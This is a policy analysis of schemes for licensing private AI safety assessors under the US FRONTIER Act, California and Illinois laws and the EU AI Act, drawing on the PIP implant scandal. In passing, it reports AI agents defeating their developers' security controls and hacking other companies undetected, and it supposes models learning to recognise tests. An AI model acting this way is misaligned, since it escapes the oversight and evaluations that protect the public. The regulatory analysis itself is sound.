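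Whoever estimates the benefits therefore has great influence over how much danger is acceptable. The developer knows most about its sales and customers, and it has the strongest reason to pick a high figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to AI companies. This is only partly right, because the IVO must assess whether the safeguards reach the target, which requires some view of the benefits. But the bill doesn't require the IVO's report to include an estimate of the benefits, so an IVO could adopt the developer's figure without writing it down. ARI has a stronger case about the release decision, because a developer doesn't need an IVO's approval to put a model on the market.

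Congress could limit the developer's influence by setting a fixed maximum probability of catastrophe that applied however useful the model was. This would be in line with Levy and Perl's argument that a public authority should set the acceptable failure rate. If the maximum were one in 10,000, a developer would gain nothing by exaggerating the model's benefits.

Supporters of the bill prefer flexibility. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that detailed technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date, and Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard without writing a single testing method into law. These are good reasons to keep benchmarks out of the statute, but weak reasons to leave out a limit on probability, which could stay the same while the tests changed. A better objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet measure such small probabilities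 for a harm that has never happened. IVOs would have to rely on expert judgement, and a limit of one in 10,000 might mainly produce estimates just below it.

The bill provides for minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could take a middle course and require every IVO to state its estimates of benefit, loss and probability and the source of each. The government could then see whether two IVOs had reached different verdicts because they used different tests or because they expected different benefits from the product. A binding cap on probability would be harder to defend in court, since Congress would have defined "acceptable" as a balance.

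### Gaining and losing a licence

An organisation applying to become an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes the benchmarks, metrics and methods the applicant would use, and how it would keep them up to date with the technology. It also covers how the applicant would prescribe corrective action and check that developers had taken it, which subcontractors it would use and how well qualified its staff are. The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the target. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions, much like the expert group in Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example.

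The finding about the plan is almost impossible to make if it is read literally. An IVO can recommend changes but can't order them, so its plan can't ensure that a developer's model is safe. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably ask whether the plan is likely to detect an unsafe model.

Government approval also reduces the freedom that private testing is meant to provide. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the June draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, calls IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". But an IVO loses its licence if it departs from its approved plan in a way that materially impairs its work. It can switch quickly to a better test only if the plan contains a sound procedure for switching, so that procedure may deserve the Under Secretary's closest attention. The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements for assessments, so a future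 holder of the office could prescribe much of the testing without a change in the law.

Judging these plans takes expert staff, but the bill authorises no spending on licensing. The draft gave licensing to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and authorised $100 million a year for the centre, compared with its current budget of $15 million. It also allowed licence fees. The bill gives licensing to the new Under Secretary instead, and its only fee pays for a register of developers. Congress could still fund the office through the annual budget. Without that money, applicants would know far more about testing than the officials who judge their plans.

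The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on any of six findings. Four are about the IVO itself: its plan was materially misleading, it failed to follow the plan, it lost its independence, or it neglected its other legal duties. The other two are about whether its work succeeds: new technology has made its methods obsolete, or models it verified have failed to reach the target.

If models learned to recognise a widely used kind of test, the test would become obsolete and every IVO that relied on it would risk losing its licence. The largest developers might then have no IVO left to hire. The Under Secretary's rules can require corrective action in some cases, which may give IVOs time to replace a method before they lose their licences.

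Under the June draft, an IVO would have lost its licence if a verified model failed, even if it had warned the developer. The bill adds a defence, for which the IVO must show that it identified the problem in a report and recommended corrective actions that would have been adequate. It must also show that the failure came from the developer's refusal to carry them out and not from any deficiency in the IVO's own work. Suppose an IVO reports that a model's protection against biological misuse is too weak and recommends a particular filter. The developer does nothing, and the protection later fails as the IVO warned. Whether the IVO keeps its licence then depends on whether the filter would have been enough.

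This is fairer than the draft, because an IVO can't force a client to act. It also gives IVOs a reason to recommend every safeguard they can think of, since an extra warning takes little effort and may save their licence. Revocation is the main penalty they face, because the bill makes them largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes.

Proving that a model missed the target would be difficult even after a disaster. If the target allows a 5% risk of catastrophe, about one in twenty models at that limit will cause one despite having met the target. A badly protected model may also do no harm for years. Fathom says the government can revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field", but when catastrophes are rare, events in the field will seldom show whether the work was sound. The Under Secretary would have to review the IVO's evidence and reasoning.

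### What happens after a bad assessment

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally. The developer may impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules. The June draft also allowed "access limitations", which the bill leaves out. If the IVO can't see something important, its report must describe the gap.

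The IVO decides how often to report, but it must report at least every six months, and the government receives each report at the same time as the developer. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is enough, and the opinion must reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report.

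This procedure does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations. A developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it hires no IVO, refuses access or misstates its response. These provisions do not penalize a developer that cooperates fully but changes nothing after a damning assessment, though it still faces publicity, and state attorneys general can ask to receive the reports.

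The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or to see whether a developer made the changes it promised. Officials can also use this power to check an IVO's work by having its findings reproduced. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of these repeat assessments or require a different IVO to do them.

An IVO must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that a model misses the target in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft allowed seven days and sent such cases to the Attorney General.

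The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A provisional order usually expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding to continue it. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years. No one else in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

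The Secretary applies a different standard from the IVO. An emergency order requires a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and the definition doesn't include the model's benefits. The $50 billion model with a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster could therefore pass its assessment and the Secretary could still have grounds to suspend it. However, the IVO might not tell the Secretary about the model, because it must refer only models that miss the target.

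### When the checks would begin

Compliance audits would start within a year of the bill becoming law. The adequacy assessments have no fixed start date, because a very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the office took its full 180 days to write the rules and another six months to license the first applicant, developers would have about two years from enactment to hire an IVO. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. The June draft required developers to hire an IVO within one year of enactment, whether or not one existed. Under that draft, the arrangement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the bill has no expiry date.

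The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed bodies, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to entry and examine their independence from the AI industry. The first report would be due a year after enactment, about when the first IVO would get its licence on the two-year timetable, so the office would not yet have any assessments to review.

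As soon as the act became law, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws that place new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. ARI objects that for years the states would be unable to act and the federal system would not yet be working. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

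## What have American states enacted?

No state has yet enacted a complete regulatory market. California will decide which organisations are competent to assess AI systems, but it doesn't require any company to hire one. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire auditors, who check whether each developer obeys the law and follows its own safety plan. Neither state sets a safety result that an AI model must achieve.

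California came closer to setting a target for private AI regulators than its final law suggests. Legislators rewrote the bill, SB 813, several times between March 2025 and August 2026. They first gave the state a larger role in deciding what counts as safe, then removed that role entirely.

### The bargain that SB 813 first offered

The bill originally offered developers protection from lawsuits if private bodies certified their AI models. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a similar proposal in 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would license the private bodies, and developers could choose whether to submit to one. If a customer misused a participating developer's model, for example to write a computer virus, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. Ball would use this protection to encourage developers to participate,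 whereas Hadfield and Clark would require companies by law to hire a private regulator.

The first version of SB 813 offered companies more legal protection than Ball did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a defence against any claim for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, unless the misconduct was intentional. Businesses that used the model would have had the same protection as its developer.

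The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, by asking whether each applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The bill didn't define "acceptable". The attorney general could have accepted or refused a plan but not changed it, and would have had to designate at least one applicant. In practice, the applicants would have proposed the target as well as the tests. Each applicant would also have audited its own independence from the AI industry.

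Fathom sponsored the bill, which in California means it was the outside group behind the proposal. It had a direct interest in the result. It told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations with the expertise to become certifiers. A coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted that anyone else in the country could qualify. Fathom's interest makes the rules on who may become a certifier, and who checks the certifiers, more important, though it doesn't make Fathom's arguments wrong.

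Supporters argued that ordinary agencies could not keep up with AI. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that independent experts could set strong standards while still answering to government. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary design but warned legislators against setting expectations too early about what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

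Opponents objected mainly to the legal protection, and legislators removed it in stages. In spring 2025 they replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) does not mention the presumption in its summary of the January 2026 version. That version let a new state commission choose the certifiers and renamed them IVOs. TechNet, a technology trade association, then complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

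### The state standards that disappeared in August

The June 2026 version of California's SB 813 came closest to Hadfield and Clark's division of work. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member state commission would have written two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered what state law already required of an AI system. Independent verification organizations would have applied the advanced standards, which would have identified systems that went substantially further.

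For the advanced standard, the commission would have needed criteria for judging whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate". These would have had to account for the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill because the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would verify them. Participation would have been voluntary, but companies that took part would have been held to a public standard.

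The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and court review. Both objections had merit, but neither justified giving up on state standards. The committee's staff suggested that expert working groups could draft the standards and the commission could adopt them through the normal procedure.

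Legislators amended SB 813 on 24 August to remove both the commission and the instruction to write standards. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter opposing the bill, welcomed these deletions. The amendments also made clear that no company had to hire an IVO. The Assembly passed the revised bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* records, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, although some commentators had written in August that the bill had failed.

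### What California now requires of an IVO

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs. Applicants must describe their qualifications and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, can manage conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An assessed company may pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

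These licence conditions are not tied to any target. Suppose two IVOs test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and both find that a skilled attacker gets useful help in about one attempt in a thousand. One IVO calls this acceptable because it tolerates one in a hundred. The other objects because it tolerates only one in ten thousand. Both may be competent and independent, and California has no standard for the acceptable rate that would show either to be wrong.

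The rules for suspending an IVO have the same gap. The agency must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards. It must also consider conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence or integrity. The 2025 version would also have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law doesn't list harm as a ground, although a serious accident might lead the agency to question an IVO's competence.

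IVOs must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding and governance, but they don't have to report what they found. Hadfield and Clark want the government to compare results across private regulators' clients, and California won't be able to do that from these reports.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the state might endorse organisations of very uneven quality. The law doesn't require a minimum amount of experience, accreditation by a recognised body or independent validation of an IVO's methods, though the agency could add such requirements.

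The alliance also argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before it decides who may verify them. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups had made nearly the opposite argument when the legislature considered the separate bill on AI auditors. They called today's AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent" and short of standards and resources. If the legislature accepted both objections, it could not require audits until there were auditors, and it could not approve auditors until it required audits. Starting with the auditors is reasonable, provided that the legislature later decides what they should verify.

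Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told CIO Dive that the law was a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected, and that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction, although its trade association had opposed SB 813 two weeks earlier.

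For now, companies have little reason to hire an IVO beyond reputation and a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive. In July, when a state commission was still going to write the standards, the proposed wording was "a standard published under this chapter". Working groups of AI engineers, safety experts and others will help identify standards, but the law doesn't explain when a standard counts as identified. The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will buy audits defensively, which would make the scheme less voluntary than it looks.

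### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It mainly covers compliance audits of the internal controls that companies need to meet state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct such audits. Auditors pay an annual fee, and anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

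Registration shows that an auditor has given the state certain information and accepted rules on independence, but not that the auditor is good at testing AI. The independence rules became weaker as the bill advanced. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client can therefore wait to apply until the report is finished, and still has a reason to please the client while writing it.

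The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That version already relied partly on a fund for auditors' fees. If few companies must commission audits, a few auditors may have to share the cost of the register, and high fees could keep out the new firms California wants to attract.

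### The governor's order

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register. The order cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months.

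It also asked state officials to study several stronger measures. Large frontier developers might have to accept IVOs working permanently inside their laboratories, for example, or build a "kill switch" that an IVO would keep testing. Since the start of 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans. Under another of the measures, outsiders would verify these plans against standards that an IVO had judged adequate. A private body would then decide how strict the standard should be, which is the kind of decision Hadfield and Clark want to leave to government.

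The officials' advice, published on 18 November, would return that decision to the state. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state could also order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

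These recommendations would restore the state standards that legislators deleted in August, and this time companies would have to meet them. A baseline standard could prescribe test methods, such as "run these tests before release," or set a target, such as "keep the chance of serious help with a biological weapon below this level." Only a target would leave IVOs free to find better tests. The legislature would have to pass a new law for either. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it and will oversee most of the work under Newsom's order.

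### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and update it every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

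Most of SB 315 follows California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An early version of the California law also required a yearly audit, but legislators removed that requirement. They had taken audits out of several other AI bills too, and the Assembly committee concluded in July 2026 that California had never enacted an audit requirement for AI.

The Illinois auditor gets access to the materials it needs and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The report must explain any important departures, recommend ways to improve compliance, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff with real authority in charge. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may read it, and the developer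 must publish a summary.

This is a compliance audit, much like the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a developer's plan promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold a meeting of senior managers if a model scores above 80%. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and held the meetings, and whether the managers had the power to stop a release. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 80% is far too high.

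The audit is still useful. For years, developers wrote and revised such plans without any legal duty to let outsiders check them, and it is easier to prove that a developer broke its plan than that the plan was inadequate. An auditor that sees the company's records might also notice dangers that the plan missed, although it has no duty to look for them. But, as under the FRONTIER Act, developers have a reason to promise little in their plans.

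OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed a more thorough review, and the California Assembly committee quotes the proposal at length. An independent evaluator would examine a developer's report on its own risks and state publicly whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the danger. This would come closer to an adequacy assessment, but someone would still have to decide what level of danger is acceptable.

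Illinois also lets developers choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises reliance on assessors that companies select. Anthropic's proposal suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that they don't depend on any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted such a fund. Leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois audits begin, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

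### Smaller steps in Connecticut and Virginia

Fathom has promoted IVOs beyond California. Connecticut's law provides for a pilot with up to five IVOs. In its letter against SB 813, TechNet identifies the Connecticut law as SB 5 and cites it, along with a proposal in Ohio, as evidence of a growing patchwork in which developers might have to satisfy incompatible state definitions of best practice.

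It would be a serious problem if several states required verification under conflicting rules. Small or voluntary schemes raise less concern, and they can show whether competent assessors exist and what their work costs. A pilot can test Hadfield and Clark's design only if the state itself decides how much risk is acceptable. If each independent verification organization (IVO) decides this for itself, the state will learn whether IVOs can do the work, but not whether a government can hold them to an outcome it requires.

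Virginia's law orders a study and creates no IVOs, so it doesn't require any Virginia company to meet a target or hire an assessor. The table compares it with the laws in California and Illinois.

| Law | Target | Assessor | Obligation | Payer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | None | IVO designated by the state | None for AI companies | The assessed company may pay the IVO | A court may consider an audit as evidence |
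| California AB 1405 | None | Registered auditor | Auditors must register from 2029 to sell or conduct covered audits | Auditors pay the state an annual fee | An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | None from the state; the developer writes its own plan | Outside auditor hired by the developer | Large frontier developers need an audit every year from 2028 | Developer | Officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary |
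| Virginia's study law | None | None | None for AI companies | No assessments to pay for | A study, with no direct effect on companies |

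## How does the European Union divide the work?

The European Union adds a step between setting a target and testing whether a product meets it. Legislators write essential requirements, which are broad descriptions of what a product must achieve. Private standards bodies turn these into technical standards. Then either the manufacturer or a notified body, a private assessor designated by a member state, judges whether the product conforms. European governments agreed on this method in 1985 and have since applied it to toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products. The AI Act of 2024 extends it to AI systems. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this choice with the EU's other digital laws, such as its data protection rules.

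The AI Act's requirements resemble the principles in Hadfield and Clark's design. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, for example, and its maker must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Act sets no number for either. In a regulatory market, each private regulator would decide how to test such requirements, while in Europe a committee makes many of those choices once for everyone. Two notified bodies that apply the same standard should therefore disagree less often than two of Hadfield and Clark's regulators. But a notified body that invents a better test can't easily impose it on a company that already meets the standard.

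### How a private standard gains legal force

The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee includes experts from industry, universities and civil society. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, EU officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

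From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Suppose a standard required makers of hiring software to test it on 5,000 past applications and keep errors below 3%. Authorities would have to presume that a system with 2% errors was accurate enough, and an official who suspected that it worked poorly for older applicants would have to produce the evidence. A company may demonstrate conformity in another way, but it then loses the presumption. Most companies would probably follow the standard, so the committee's 3% would work much like a target.

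Hadfield and Clark's complaint about a democratic deficit applies here, and the rush to finish the AI standards has strengthened it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that an AI standard can skip the usual final vote if its draft does well in a consultation. Comments from that consultation are then left for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made.

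The Commission's review is the main public safeguard, and there is some evidence that the Commission takes it seriously. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard that Hadfield and Clark also criticise, did not match the AI Act's aims, and requested a new standard.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The Act lists eight areas in which certain uses of AI are high-risk. Only one of them, biometrics, can require assessment by a notified body. When AI is a safety component of an already regulated product, the assessment follows that product's own law.

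| Type of AI | Who assesses conformity | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The maker, if harmonised standards exist and it applies them in full; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The maker or a notified body, depending on the product's law | 2 August 2028 |
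| General-purpose models | No conformity assessment; the EU's AI Office supervises the developer | Since 2 August 2025 |

A maker that assesses its own AI system must check that its quality management system complies with the law, that its technical documentation shows the AI system meets the essential requirements, and that its development process matches that documentation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these requirements from the Act. A company selling software that ranks job applicants can therefore decide for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. Public authorities can investigate later, but no independent body has to agree before the product goes on sale.

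The European Commission can require assessment by notified bodies for these other uses without a new act of the legislature. *Article 43* requires it to consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even where it works badly.

If the maker of a biometric system uses a notified body, it may normally choose any one. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority does the notified body's job. A substantial change to any high-risk system requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented in advance do not require one.

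### Who licenses the notified bodies

Each member state has a notifying authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. Under the European Commission's *Article 28*, the officials who decide on a designation must not be the ones who assessed the applicant. The European Commission's *Article 31* sets the licence conditions. A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors, and must not offer consultancy that conflicts with that independence. It must always have enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data, and it must have liability insurance unless its government takes on the liability.

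The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of each designation, and they have between two weeks and two months to object. If nobody does, the body can certify products for the whole EU market. A careless authority in one country can therefore license an assessor for all 27. As a partial safeguard, the Commission must investigate doubts about a notified body's competence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*. If the national authority fails to act on the findings, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

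These conditions apply to the tester, as California's conditions for IVOs do. Unlike California, the EU also sets requirements for the products themselves, but they are so broad that a notified body needs standards to apply them consistently.

### One standard and a new deadline

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) found that one harmonised standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

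That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its reference in the Official Journal to 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It does not set an accuracy level for face-recognition systems. No harmonised standard yet covers the essential requirements for the systems themselves, so if the rules for biometrics applied today, every maker would have to use a notified body.

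Several other standards are at the consultation stage, including one on risk management, which the two associations issued as a draft in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts publication of the cybersecurity standard in January 2027, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts publication of the logging standard at the end of May. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal three months after adoption. At the same pace, the logging standard would gain legal force around the end of August, leaving companies about three months to prepare for the December deadline.

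The designation of national authorities also fell behind. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, adopted in July 2026, cites both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It moved the start date for the eight listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

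The postponement also affects products sold after the rules start. A high-risk system already on the market by then can stay there without an assessment, and the company can sell new units of the same model, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid calling later changes significant.

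### General-purpose models take another route

General-purpose models that might help someone make a weapon, the ones that worry Hadfield and Clark most, don't go to a notified body for approval. The Commission supervises their developers through its AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has requested no standards for these models and relies on a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for outside evaluation in many cases but lets each developer define the level of risk it will accept. Following the code doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity.

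A government office therefore supervises the developer directly, but the developer still sets its own risk thresholds, as it does under the Illinois law. The office does use its powers to question developers. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The July amendment created one unusual role for notified bodies. For example, if a company builds a face-recognition system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The company pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work immediately. This stops the company from choosing a lenient assessor, though few systems are likely to fall under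 the rule.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

The EU has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, so there is a long record of how the method works when a failure can injure people. The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade gel but filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

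In October 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the visits, PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file for the implants, but it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

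Purchase records might have exposed the fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each, so it needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes, at least two-thirds of the gel came from somewhere else. An auditor can do this sum without medical knowledge, but has to ask for the invoices. TÜV Rheinland had the power to visit unannounced and order tests, but the directive then in force did not generally require it to do either, as the EU's Court of Justice later held in a dispute over liability.

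Surgeons in France noticed that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory, found that PIP was using unapproved gel, and stopped sales. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. A British government review in 2012 found the implants two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

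The US Food and Drug Administration, a public regulator, inspected the factory in 2000, ten years before the scandal. PIP was selling salt-water implants in America at the time, and the FDA sent it a warning letter about its manufacturing controls. The inspectors didn't uncover the industrial gel either, so public inspection didn't guarantee that it would be found. But they did find serious problems at the factory, and TÜV Rheinland kept certifying its quality system until 2010.

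### Repairing the checks

The first reforms came in September 2013. The EU introduced mandatory joint assessments, in which an official from the Commission and experts from two other member states help the national authority examine a notified body. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years.

A 2017 regulation on medical devices turned most of these ideas into binding law and addressed the gaps exposed by the PIP case almost one by one.

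| Gap at PIP | Rule in the 2017 regulation |
|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland announced every visit | The notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years |
| It never had an implant tested | During an unannounced visit, it must test a sample of devices or check samples from production |
| It never looked at purchase records | For the highest-risk devices, it must check, where appropriate, that quantities of materials match quantities of finished devices |

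National authorities must also re-examine a sample of the files that each notified body has approved. However, the binding rule requires an unannounced visit every five years, which is weaker than the recommendation of every three.

The AI Act adopts only some of these lessons. It requires periodic audits and lets notified bodies run their own tests on AI systems, but it doesn't require unannounced visits. A dishonest AI company could show the assessor a cautious version of its system and sell a different one, without having to hide any physical materials. The notified body could catch this by obtaining the system as an ordinary customer and repeating some of its tests.

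### Fewer assessors and a long queue

Some notified bodies needed stricter supervision. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant based on a design that its manufacturer had withdrawn because it harmed patients. They presented it to notified bodies as a real product and found some willing to approve it. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices that year and fewer than 60 by 2018, after several years of joint assessments.

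The 2017 regulation then required every notified body to apply for a new designation. The first one succeeded in January 2019, fourteen months after applications opened. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only 20 bodies had qualified.

British notified bodies, including the first to qualify, lost their EU status because of Brexit. LRQA, a large British firm, chose to leave the market. Other competent bodies were still waiting for a decision, and by 2025 about 50 had qualified. The numbers therefore don't show that the EU expelled dozens of bad assessors, and the count doesn't measure the quality of their work. A comparison of the safety records of devices approved by the bodies that left and by those that stayed would be better evidence.

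The shortage is easier to document. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were still valid, and about 17,000 of them were due to expire between January and May 2024. A new certificate usually took more than a year. Children's heart specialists warned that manufacturers were withdrawing devices that sold in small numbers because a new certificate cost too much. Notified bodies blamed part of the delay on manufacturers that applied late or sent incomplete files.

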